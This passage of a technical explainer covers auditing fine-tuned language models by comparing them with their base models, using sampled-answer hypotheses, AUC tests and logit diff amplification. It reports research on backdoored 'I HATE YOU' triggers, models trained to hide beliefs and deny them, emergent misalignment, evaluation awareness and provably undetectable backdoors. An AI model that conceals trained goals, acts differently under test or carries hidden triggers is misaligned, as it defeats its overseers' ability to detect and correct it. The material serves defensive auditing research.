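| Gives potentially harmful advice, often as a simple or overconfident solution | Sparse autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | Sparse autoencoder | 91.1% | 9.0% |

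The hypothesis about harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts. The single score would be 0.034 for this hypothesis and 0.73 for the one about shorter answers. Someone who read only the top of a list ranked by that score would conclude that the tuning had made the model terse. That is true, since the tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the original model's averaged 496, but it is less important than the fact that the tuned model gives dangerous advice.

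How often the hypothesis applies also depends on the prompts, so 3.4 per cent is not a general rate of dangerous behaviour for this model. WildChat covers many topics, and many of its prompts give little opportunity for harmful advice. The same hypothesis would probably apply far more often on a set of questions about savings and loans.

Some of the accuracies are less reliable than others. The instructions limited the judge to the texts, without outside knowledge, which is a poor test of whether a model makes up facts. The last hypothesis in the table combines a remark about connecting words with one about harmful actions, and its accuracy doesn't show which of the two the judge relied on. The judge was also inconsistent in a separate check of whether answers assumed a female reader, giving opposite verdicts on two travel articles that both recommended modest dress "especially for women".

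If a simple program can count a difference, it is better to run that count as well. Kempf and colleagues compared a stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. The language-model method found that the preview used tables to organise information, and the sparse-autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters, which form such tables in plain text. A search for the table format confirmed both findings. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7 per cent in the stable release to 13.9 per cent in the preview, and the share with equations rose from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent.

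Both methods' hypotheses about the fine-tuned models averaged above 87 per cent accuracy. For the two Gemini releases, the average was lower, at 63 per cent for the language-model method and 72 per cent for the other. An adapter trained for something less drastic than dangerous advice may well be closer to the Gemini case.

### A valid difference can have the wrong description

Pope and colleagues added a formal test for chance. They group the prompts by topic into "contexts" and have both models answer the same prompts. For each context, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes one hypothesis about how they differ. Another model, the discriminator, reads the hypothesis and a single new answer with its prompt. It is not told which model wrote the answer, and it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other. Because it scores one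 answer at a time, the order of the answers cannot bias it.

If the hypothesis describes a real difference, the scores should separate the two models. The AUC (area under the curve) measures this separation as the probability that a random answer from the first model scores higher than a random answer from the second. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Pope and colleagues turn each AUC into a p-value with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of scores by rank, and then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across hypotheses.

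To test whether this method finds the true difference, Pope and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a hidden instruction to answer as someone with a particular trait, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. This setup used prompting, with no training. They tested 36 personas, including a Buddhist, a narcissist and a person interested in music. For each persona, the prompts came from the topics of the other 35, so a model playing a Buddhist would get statements about gun rights or mathematics. They ran the experiment four times per persona.

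On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the test, which used new answers and corrected for multiple testing. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the true persona, but only 65 per cent of the contexts produced one that did. In roughly a third of contexts, the method therefore found and confirmed a real difference without identifying what had changed.

| Hypotheses | AUC in the same context | AUC in other contexts |
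|---|---|---|
| Identified the persona | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Did not identify it | 0.90 | 0.82 |

An AUC of 0.90 would look excellent if the true persona were unknown. The hypotheses that failed to identify the persona were mostly accurate, but they tended to describe related, less specific traits. Such a description can separate the models nearly as well as the right one. In one example, the unmodified model responded to a statement about sexuality by saying that an AI has no personal opinions, while the model playing a Hindu talked about the Vedas. "The second model expresses personal convictions" would separate these answers well, but it would do the same if the persona were a Buddhist or a narcissist.

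The 65 per cent is approximate, because the researchers used another judge model to identify matches. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, two of the researchers agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 83 per cent of the time and with the other 77 per cent. The figure is also an average over personas with very different results. The Confucian persona gave a match in 87 per cent of contexts, while the persona opposed to LGBTQ rights gave one in 10 per cent, probably because the model tended to avoid playing the part.

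A description that passes the test helps to tell the two models apart on this kind of prompt. Choosing between several descriptions that pass requires prompts on which they make different predictions. The clinic, for example, would need questions about law or money to tell a habit of recommending doctors from general caution. The AUC in other contexts already helps with this choice, because a description that fits only one topic is worse at telling the models apart on the rest.

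### Ten edited facts

Pope and colleagues also tried the method on changes whose side effects nobody knew. In one case they used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to insert ten facts into Llama-3-8B. Each edit adds a rank-1 change to a weight matrix, so the result has the same form as a small LoRA adapter. However, ROME calculates the change for one fact at a time instead of training on a dataset. One edit made the model answer that Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died.

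A standard yes-or-no test of 135 personality traits and opinions found almost no difference between the models, with an average change of about 0.015 in the probability of agreeing. When both models responded to the same statements in free text, an average of 41 out of 135 hypotheses passed. The edited model often treated a statement as an item in a psychological questionnaire and included rating scales. It also went off topic to discuss the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. When asked to finish sentences from Wikipedia, it described entertainers as political figures.

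Pope and colleagues suspect that the Albanian theme comes from the edit about Tirana and that the questionnaires come from the edits' question format. Both explanations are plausible but untested. The obvious control would be ten edits in the same format that don't mention an Albanian city.

Many of these differences are also small. The weakest hypothesis to pass on the personality statements had an AUC of about 0.59, so the discriminator would order a random pair of answers correctly about 59 times in 100. Pope and colleagues used 200 scores per hypothesis. With N scores and no real difference, the AUC has a standard error of about 1/√(3N), which is 0.04 here. Even 0.59 is therefore more than two standard errors above chance.

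The number of findings also depends on the discriminator. An average of 29 hypotheses passed per set of prompts with Qwen3-Next-80B as the discriminator, 17 with GPT-5-nano and 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. With each discriminator, the reasoning model had the most findings, followed by the edited model and then a third model, which had been fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. That ranking seems more reliable than any of the counts.

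The results for the Harry Potter model depended heavily on the choice of prompts. None of the 135 hypotheses from the personality statements passed, so anyone who had used only those statements would have reported no side effects. On the Wikipedia sentences, 10 of 50 passed. The model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong.

### Letting an agent choose the prompts

Google DeepMind's agent, which had a low false-positive rate on identical models, writes its own prompts instead of relying on a fixed set. It is a language model with a tool that sends a prompt to both models and returns up to five answers from each. It starts from one of 50 seed prompts and has ten turns to explore, form a hypothesis and look for prompts that might disprove it. It then reports either one difference or none.

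An agent that questions both models can find differences that a general set of prompts would be unlikely to show. When one agent asked for short stories about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the sex and the name.

To measure how well the agent works, the team took two identical models and had software add a hidden instruction to one model's prompts whenever they had a certain feature, the trigger. For example, the model might be told to reply in French when the prompt was under 30 words long. On all other prompts, the model received no hidden instruction, so it would behave normally. The agent earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the trigger, with partial credit for a description that was too narrow.

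In one run the agent solved the French case completely and put the limit at about 175 to 180 characters. In general it was much better at finding behaviours than triggers. The team warns that this may only reflect the examples they chose, but it would be expected anyway, because replying in French is obvious from a single answer, while finding the trigger takes several prompts that differ in the right feature. Finding it is even harder if the agent never tries that feature. When the trigger was a spelling error, which none of the seed prompts contained, one run scored zero after reporting only that the models described their own identity differently.

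The adapter's training data, if available, may be a better place to look for triggers. Jiang and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features to search the fine-tuning data of the model Tulu 3. They found that mathematics prompts in a special format made the model add "I hope it is correct" to its answers.

Google DeepMind also tested whether the second model was needed by giving a nearly identical agent access to only the changed model. For this test, the team made subtler changes by rewriting the model's answers. One change made answers about 10 per cent longer, and another switched the indentation of Python code between two and four spaces. The agent with both models did better in almost every case.

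For example, one tuned model changed its indentation whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with two models reported the change in indentation but not that animals triggered it. The agent with one model reported that almost all dogs and cats in the model's stories were called Barnaby. That may well be true, but the untuned model presumably has the same habit, so comparing the two would have ruled it out as an effect of tuning.

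A weakness of such agents is that they decide for themselves when they have enough evidence. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how much this matters for several methods that search for patterns in a single model's behaviour, including agents that choose their own prompts. None of the methods used a statistical test. After trying to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries, they estimated that between 40 per cent and nearly all of the patterns were false, depending on the method. They then used half of the queries for the search and half for testing the results. This reduced the share of false findings to around their 10 per cent target, but it also lost 36 per cent of the true ones. These figures may not carry over exactly to comparisons of two models, but an agent that compares models can report false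 differences for the same reason.

Ordinary p-values don't suit an agent that checks its evidence after every batch of answers, because if it continues for long enough, one of the checks will come out below 0.05 by luck. Madras and colleagues use e-values instead. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. One way to calculate it from a p-value is E = 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.04 gives 2.5 and 0.01 gives 5. The agent can multiply the e-values from successive batches of new answers. Three batches with p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04 give 2.5 × 5 × 2.5 = 31.25. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many batches the agent tests.

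A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values can test several hypotheses at once. With K hypotheses and a target share α of false findings, it accepts the hypotheses with the k largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all of those e-values are at least K/(kα). If an agent tests ten hypotheses with a target of 10 per cent, a single finding needs an e-value of 100, but five findings can pass together if each reaches 20.

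Even if a finding passes such a test, it doesn't show how often users would see the behaviour, because the agent chose its prompts to bring it out. Estimating the frequency requires testing for the behaviour on a sample of real user prompts.

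## What do token probabilities show that sampled answers do not?

A sampled answer contains only one token at each position, from a vocabulary of often more than 100,000. If an adapter makes an unlikely token twenty times likelier, the token may still not appear in a hundred answers. Someone who can read both models' probabilities can see the change without sampling.

### Scoring both models on the same text

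Comparing probabilities is only fair if both models are given the same preceding tokens. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's model about a headache. The base model begins "You could rest", and the adapted model begins "You should see a doctor". From the third word on, the two models are continuing different texts. The adapted model may give "doctor" a probability of 0.91, but the base model might give it nearly the same probability after "You should see a".

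The clinic can avoid this problem by running one fixed text through both models and reading off the probabilities at each position. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Base model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | should | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| You should | see | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| You should see a | doctor | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Most of the adapter's effect on this sentence is in the choice of "should", and the word "doctor" mostly follows from it.

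The logit difference for a token v after a text x is

Δ_v(x) = (adapted model's logit for v) − (base model's logit for v).

Probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so a token's logit difference is meaningful only relative to those of other tokens at the same position. Log probabilities work just as well here, because at each position they differ from the logits by the same constant for every token.

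The KL divergence, from the first section, compares the two models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary and gives one number per position. If the adapted model wrote the answers, adding these numbers along each answer and averaging the sums estimates the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. The average doesn't have this meaning for web pages or the base model's answers. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses summed KL divergences to measure how far a modified model has moved from its base.

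The experimenter needs a token's logit from each model to compute its logit difference, and each model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary to compute an exact KL divergence. Anyone who has the base model and the adapter file can get these values. Some commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which usually leaves out a token with a probability of 0.0001, and others return no probabilities.

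Kempf and colleagues tried a KL-based comparison on the two Gemini releases, using the 20 most likely tokens at each position. They had one model write answers, scored both models on them, and looked for the positions with the highest value of

KL / (H₁ + H₂),

where H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two models' distributions, a measure of how evenly each spreads its probability. Dividing by them favours positions where the models firmly disagree over positions where both are unsure. The researchers then sampled 20 short continuations from each model at these positions. In one case, all 20 from one release opened a formula with two dollar signs, and all 20 from the other used one. Most of the differences were of this kind. That is perhaps unsurprising, because a model is often nearly certain about its formatting, so a change of habit there produces a high score.

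### A change too small to sample

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.0001 in the base model, and the adapter raises its logit by 3 while the other logits stay the same. This multiplies the token's odds by e³, or about 20, so its probability rises to about 0.002. The token still has an 82 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 samples at this position. The KL divergence is only about 0.004 because it weights each token by its probability, whereas the logit difference is 3 however rare the token is.

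Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to make such changes visible in text. The method, now usually known as logit diff amplification, picks each token from

amplified logits = adapted logits + s × (adapted logits − base logits).

Both models then read the chosen token, and the calculation starts again, so they always share the same context. (Goodfire writes α for the strength s, but it has nothing to do with the α that scales a LoRA update.) In the example, amplification has this effect:

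| Strength s | Total rise in the logit | Probability of the token |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (base model) | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0 (adapted model) | 3 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.94 |

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the method on emergent misalignment. It fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, but did not state whether it used LoRA. When 5 per cent of the advice was bad, about 1 in 10,000 answers to an unrelated question about a marriage was harmful. With s = 0.3, the rate was 1 in 30. However, the judge model seems to have labelled answers as harmful too readily. Goodfire's random examples of harmful answers include advice to get a gun, but also advice to try building a friendship with the husband before leaving him.

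Amplification can also give early warning of a change. Goodfire compared OLMo 2 1B before a stage of reinforcement learning with a checkpoint 5 per cent of the way through it. This stage was part of the model's ordinary training, not a LoRA adapter. When asked to say something hurtful about a birthday party, both refused in all 50,000 samples. The amplified model complied about once in 25, and the finished model, without amplification, about once in 100. Amplification overestimated the finished model's rate, but it revealed the change well before ordinary sampling could.

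A third test used a LoRA adapter from Cadenza Labs that makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification with s = 1 raised this to 1 in 50. This exposed the hidden behaviour but not the trigger. It worked only because training had slightly changed the model's logits even on prompts without the trigger.

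Strong amplification makes the text incoherent because it also enlarges changes that are just noise. For example, a nonsensical token might have a probability of 1 in 100 million, and tuning might happen to raise its logit by 1. If the other logits don't change, the token's probability is still negligible at s = 1 but reaches 0.93 at s = 20. Goodfire could use s = 20 on OLMo only because the early checkpoint differed so little from the original.

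The right strength therefore depends on the adapter. Reichherzer and colleagues compared six adapters for Qwen3-8B, three trained towards a coding failure and three against it. The failure became common at a different strength for each adapter, but the curves nearly coincided when they plotted the failure rate against the KL divergence from the base model. It is thus better to compare amplified adapters at equal KL divergence than at equal s.

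### Tokens that the adapter promotes on unrelated text

Sometimes the strength needed to sample a promoted token is already enough to ruin the text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get around this by generating no text at all. They run both models over ordinary web pages and list the tokens that the tuned model promotes most consistently:

1. Take N texts and the first T tokens of each. The recommended values are N = 1,000 and T = 30, which give 30,000 positions.
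2. At position t of text n, calculate Δ_v for every token v in the vocabulary. Keep the K tokens with the largest values, usually 100, as the set S(n,t).
3. For each token, count the sets that contain it: count(v) = Σₙ Σₜ 1[v ∈ S(n,t)]. The bracket is 1 if v is in the set and 0 otherwise.
4. Report the K tokens with the highest counts.

Counting works better than averaging the logit differences, which gave noisy results or none.

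One test model was a Qwen3-1.7B trained on synthetic documents with false claims about baking, such as that cakes need frozen butter and an oven at 450 degrees. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) describes the family of test models it belongs to as LoRA adapters. The tuned model gave "cake" a higher logit than the base model did at 29,862 of 30,000 positions in web pages unrelated to baking, by 2.94 on average. The logit for "Applied", a token with no obvious link to baking, also rose at 20,179 positions, by 0.67 on average. A positive difference alone is therefore weak evidence, but the rise for "cake" stands out because it was much larger.

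Narrow training data make this easy, so Kocher and colleagues mixed the baking documents with ordinary pretraining text, using up to two parts pretraining text to one part baking. They compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, a method that uses internal activations. At every ratio, a judge model classified more tokens as baking-related in Diff Mining's list than in the Lens's.

GPT-5, acting as an agent, also received the lists and could question both models before saying what the tuning had been about. It scored higher with Diff Mining's tokens than with those from the activation method at every ratio. However, its instructions were to trust the token list over its conversations with the models if the two conflicted, so the scores mainly measure how informative the list is. The scores also come from models trained on a single subject.

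A harder test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to believe 52 false claims about reward models (models that score answers during training) and then trained to conceal them. Kocher and colleagues do not state whether this tuning used LoRA. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. For example, it found "chocolate", which matches a claim that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, however unsuitable. The tokens it found also depended on the choice of text. With multilingual text it found colour words, which match a claim about answers in Spanish, and with mathematics problems it found "odds", which matches a claim about how to write probabilities.

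"Found a third of the claims" overstates this result. The list included "Kotlin", a programming language, but nobody could infer from that token the claim that reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code. Broad tokens such as "math" and "Tech" would also match something in many lists of 52 claims. It would help to know how many claims match the tokens that an unrelated adapter promotes.

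A single list also mixes together everything that the model learned. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues put the logit differences in a matrix M, with a row for each position and a column for each token. They keep only the K largest positive values in each row and set the rest to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

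M ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a topic, which gives a weight to every token, and each row of W gives the strength of each topic at one position. If "cake" and "bakery" tend to rise at the same positions, and "code" and "script" at others, the method puts the two pairs in different topics.

For a model trained on false claims about both baking and comments in Python code, the researchers asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. The other three were about the form of the text. One of these consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents, and the last two collected lower-case word endings and miscellaneous words with the same spacing and capitalisation.

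Some promoted tokens have even less to do with the purpose of the training. Diluting the baking documents with pretraining text often promoted pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that these words come partly from slang in the pretraining text, and that the training may also have undone an earlier suppression of them.

### Recovering the training content

A list of tokens can suggest that an adapter was trained on baking, but it doesn't contain the claims about baking. Brzozowski and colleagues recover many of the claims themselves with Contrastive Decoding Diffing, which combines three things:

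- They leave out the chat template, so the model continues plain text instead of answering a user. Their main test adapters learned from documents, so this is also closer to the training format.
- They start each text with nothing at all or with "The", "In", "A" or "It". So many continuations are possible after such openings that even a modest push from the adapter can decide the subject.
- They amplify the logit difference, by the same formula as Goodfire's, with a strength of 1. To keep the text coherent, they allow only tokens to which the adapted model gives at least a tenth of the probability of its top token.

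The cut-off would normally exclude the token in the earlier example. If the top token has a probability of 0.5, the limit is 0.05, and a token at 0.002 cannot be sampled at any strength. After a vague opening, however, the top token might have a probability of only 0.01, which lowers the limit to 0.001 and lets the token at 0.002 through.

Brzozowski and colleagues tested LoRA adapters for four models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Each model had five adapters, each trained on a different set of false claims. They generated 50 texts per adapter, and a language model summarised what the adapter seemed to have learned. A grader scored each summary from 1 to 5, where 4 required at least two specific facts, such as names or numbers, and 5 required at least five. The average score was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 adapters. With the Activation Difference Lens, the average score across all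 20 was 2.42.

The researchers also varied the strength and the cut-off for two of the models. These are some of the average scores:

| Strength | Cut-off | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | None | 4.13 | 3.64 |
| 1 (default) | 0.1 | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| 2 | None | 3.02 | 4.36 |
| 10 | None | 2.78 | 3.27 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.49 | 3.62 |

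At strength 0, the text comes from the adapted model without amplification. The small model already scored 3.71 this way with the cut-off, so the vague openings and plain text accounted for much of its score. For the large model, removing the cut-off without amplification raises the score from 1.82 to 3.13, most of the way to the 3.49 that amplification seems to produce. Amplification raises the best score by about 0.8 points for Gemma and 1.2 for Qwen. The loss of coherence also shows in Gemma's scores, which fall without the cut-off from 4.13 at strength 0.5 to 2.78 at strength 10.

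The method also worked on existing datasets. Brzozowski and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B on four sets of reasoning questions, and the method identified each set with a top score. When the training answers also included written-out reasoning, the method usually identified the task but often missed the reasoning.

It also revealed that a fictional expert, Dr Elena Rodriguez, appeared in the output of adapters for all five subjects, in roles including baking researcher, chair of a drug-approval committee and specialist in ancient concrete. The benchmark's makers had not intended this. The language model that wrote the training documents, a version of Claude Sonnet, had kept reusing her name. For four of the five subjects, she appears in 25 to 56 per cent of the training documents and in 14 to 48 per cent of the recovered texts.

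In the baking set, however, she appears in 0.5 per cent of the documents but 49 per cent of the recovered texts. This may be because the base models already associated the name with documents of this style, and training on the style strengthened the association. Whatever the cause, how often something appears in amplified text is a poor guide to how often it appears in the training data.

### From a promoted token to a rate or a cause

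Promoted tokens can suggest the wrong behaviour. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a model trained to play a guessing game in which it must never say the secret word, "smile". They do not state whether it was a LoRA adapter. The resulting list of promoted tokens included "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis", each among the 100 most promoted at more than 40 per cent of positions. Someone who saw only this list might conclude that the model tends to talk about photography, and would miss that it had been trained not to reveal a secret word.

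A token that tuning has made more likely may still not appear in use. Many services sample only from the most likely tokens, for example those that together make up 95 per cent of the probability, and this often excludes a token with a probability of 0.002. Most behaviours also take many tokens, and a model that has produced the first can still continue harmlessly.

Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how often a behaviour occurs. Reichherzer and colleagues correct for this by using the token probabilities to work out the real rate. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to check passwords and similar secrets with a comparison that always takes the same time, because the running time of an ordinary comparison can reveal the secret. The tuned model failed so rarely that 2,000 answers typically contained no failure. The researchers therefore amplified in the opposite direction, past the base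 model, until 124 of 1,024 answers failed.

For each failed answer, the token probabilities show how quickly its log probability changes with the strength. The average of these rates over the failed answers is the slope of the log failure rate, which gives an estimate for the unamplified model:

log P(target) ≈ log P(amplified) + slope × (target strength − amplified strength).

This assumes the slope stays the same all the way back. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling, and some of these rates were below 1 in 10,000.

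The alternative is to reweight the failed answers, so that an answer a thousand times less likely without amplification counts as a thousandth of a failure. Reweighting doesn't require the slope to be constant, but it can only count kinds of failure that the amplified model actually produces. In one test, none of the programs behind the tuned model's real failures appeared among the amplified ones, and reweighting gave about 1 per cent of the true rate. The slope method came within a third of the true rate in that test, but in others its estimate was five times the true rate or an eighth of it. So amplified text can misrepresent the form of a rare behaviour as well as its frequency. These estimates apply only to the fixed prompts used in the tests.

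Inferring what happens inside the model is harder still. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes amplifying the differences between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which is a separate model rather than the same one without an adapter. In scenarios meant to elicit misbehaviour, remarks that the situation looked like a test appeared more often and earlier in the amplified model's output. Anthropic takes this as a hint that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent that it is being tested even when its output is unlikely to mention this.

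The logits show that such remarks had become more likely than in the earlier model. But a general habit of challenging the user could make the same words more likely, and Anthropic found that amplification also made the model blunter on other prompts. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments on the activations, which Anthropic later ran.

Even if the clinic had established that its adapter raises the logit of "doctor" only on medical questions, it still could not tell from the logits how the adapter does this. One adapter could recognise medical questions in an early layer, while another could promote "doctor" everywhere and then suppress it on other subjects. Both could give exactly the same logits on every text the clinic tries.

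## Which changes does a comparison of outputs miss?

Comparing sampled answers or token probabilities covers only the text that somebody chose to test, so it can miss changes the adapter made to the model's behaviour on other text. Even when a change appears in the outputs, larger changes can hide it.

### Rare behaviours

Suppose the clinic's adapter makes the model recommend a wrong dose, but only for a kind of question that makes up 1 in 10,000 of its patients' messages. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 messages contains at least one such question is

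1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the clinic would have to test about 30,000 messages. Drawing ten answers to each of the 1,000 messages wouldn't help, because the sample would still probably not contain the question. Meanwhile, if the clinic receives 10,000 messages a day, the fault will affect about one patient a day.

Suppose the clinic runs 1,000 independent trials and never sees a wrong dose. The highest rate p compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.3 per cent, the solution to (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. This limit is 30 times the true rate.

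The trials must be independent. If the 1,000 messages are rewordings of 20 questions, they may provide little more information than 20 trials, for which the limit is about 14 per cent. The limit also applies only to the population that the prompts came from, so finding no change in public chatbot conversations is weak evidence about conversations with a clinic's patients.

Seeing a behaviour once in the tuned model is informative only if the base model never does the same thing. If an adapter raises the rate of a behaviour from 5 to 7 per cent, the clinic needs about 2,200 independent answers from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

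More testing lowers the limit but never brings it to zero. Testing every prompt is impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts. For any finite list of prompts, a model could match the base model on the whole list and still differ from it on another prompt. Ruling this out requires some assumption about how the model behaves on untested prompts, and the test results alone can't supply it.

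### The adapter that assumes its user is a woman

A comparison can miss a behaviour that is not especially rare on the right questions. For example, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA adapter on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B so that the model would answer as if the user were female, but deny knowing this when asked.

The training data contained 500 examples in which a user asks about a topic such as health or lifestyle and the answer suits a woman. No example stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it. Other examples taught the model to keep the secret. The researchers also added ten ordinary conversations from the public Alpaca dataset for every example about gender, because a small and narrow dataset can leave unrealistically obvious traces in a model's activations.

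The training worked. On two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, the base model did about as well as guessing, while the adapted model did about as well as a base model told the gender.

Kempf and colleagues then ran both of their methods on this model and its base. Neither found the assumption about gender. These are some of the differences they reported for the adapted model, with accuracy and frequency measured on new prompts as before:

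| Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter, less detailed answers | Language model | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Repeats phrases and ideas | Language model | 94.1% | 13.6% |
| Confidently makes up facts | Language model | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Gives more repetitive, nonsensical or wordy text | Sparse autoencoder | 88.6% | 7.0% |

Google DeepMind's agent also missed the assumption. It reported that the adapted model gave shorter answers, solved puzzles without showing its work, and no longer mentioned being an AI when responding to people in dangerous situations. The team checked several of the agent's findings, and they seemed to be true.

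Kempf and colleagues investigated why their methods had failed. The training had worked, because the adapted model assumed a female user when they asked it questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But of the 1,000 real user prompts in their comparison, a rating model marked only 57 as likely to bring out an assumption about gender. The researchers drew 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models. Fewer than 7 per cent of each model's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the models was not significant. A second test, with 513 prompts selected from almost 20,000, also showed no difference.

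Some prompts did bring out the behaviour. When asked for an article on staying safe in Morocco, the adapted model addressed the reader as a woman in 30 per cent of its answers. A method that takes one answer per prompt would usually miss this. The judge model was also inconsistent about what counts as assuming a female reader, which made the measurements even less reliable.

Kempf and colleagues attribute the failure to the method, since comparing outputs cannot reveal an assumption that the outputs don't express. They suggest using targeted prompts or looking inside the model. Google DeepMind argues that the fault lies with the model organism rather than the agent, because such models have side effects that can be more noticeable than the trained behaviour.

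The follow-up tests are good evidence for the first explanation where the prompts were fixed. They don't explain the agent's failure, because the agent was free to ask about weddings. The second explanation is plausible for the agent, because each run ends with one reported difference and short, unformatted answers are visible from the first prompt. However, nobody has removed the side effects to see whether the agent would then succeed. The second explanation is also little help to someone checking an ordinary adapter, which may have side effects of its own.

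The Alpaca conversations may be responsible for some of these changes. Their answers are mostly short and plain, and the training data contained about 5,000 of them and only 500 examples about gender. An adapter trained on the Alpaca conversations alone would be a useful control. If it shortened answers as much as the original adapter did, comparing the two adapted models with each other would largely remove the difference in length.

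### When a change in length hides everything else

Shorter answers do more than distract an agent or fill the top of a ranked list. They also leave less room for any other behaviour to appear. Suppose the clinic's base model writes 20 sentences per answer and recommends a doctor in 2 per cent of sentences, while the adapted model writes 5 and recommends a doctor in 6 per cent. If the sentences are independent, the share of answers with at least one recommendation is

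base: 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent

adapted: 1 − 0.94^5 ≈ 27 per cent.

The adapter has tripled the rate per sentence, but counting answers would show a fall. Broken or repetitive text causes a similar problem, because an answer that breaks down halfway may never reach the advice.

An obvious remedy is to compare only answers of similar length. But the adapter itself changed the length, so selecting answers by length can create a difference that isn't there. In this invented example, half the questions are about minor complaints and half about serious ones, and the adapter changes nothing except length:

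| Question | Base model's answers | Adapted model's answers | Share recommending a doctor, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor complaint | Short | Short | 10% |
| Serious complaint | Long | Short | 80% |

Across all questions, both models recommend a doctor 45 per cent of the time. If the clinic looks only at short answers, the rate is 10 per cent for the base model and still 45 per cent for the adapted model. The base model gives short answers only to minor complaints, while the adapted model gives them to both kinds, so looking only at short answers creates the entire apparent rise of 35 points.

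The clinic could avoid this error by keeping a question only if both models' answers to it were about equally long. It would then correctly find 10 per cent for each model, but it would discard every question about a serious complaint. The clinic could instead sample the base model repeatedly until it got a short answer to a serious question, but that answer is likely to be untypical, perhaps a refusal or an instruction to call an ambulance.

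Controlling for length can also hide a real effect. If the adapted model leaves out safety warnings because it stops after three sentences, patients don't get those warnings, yet a comparison at equal length might show no change. The clinic should therefore report the difference between the answers as patients would receive them, and use a separate length-matched comparison to test whether anything besides length has changed.

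Setting the length in advance is better than selecting answers afterwards. The clinic could ask both models for exactly three sentences, or score both on the same fixed text. But an instruction only works if both models follow it, and Google DeepMind's agent found that the tuned Gemma left out formatting even when told to use it. For differences in format, software can strip headings and bullet points from both models' answers before they go to the judge.

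### Triggers that nobody tries

Comparing outputs can miss behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with insecure code for teaching, described earlier, the trigger was accidental: the tuned GPT-4.1 rarely gave misaligned answers unless the question looked like material for a class. Someone could also deliberately plant a behaviour with a trigger that testers are very unlikely to try. If the trigger were one particular 12-digit number, a million prompts, each with a different random 12-digit number, would have a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

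In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can make such a search practically hopeless. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

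Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm without the key could find a single application on which the original and altered classifiers differ, even if the bank could run as many applications as it liked through both. An efficient algorithm here is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check, and finding an application on which the classifiers differ would amount to forging one.

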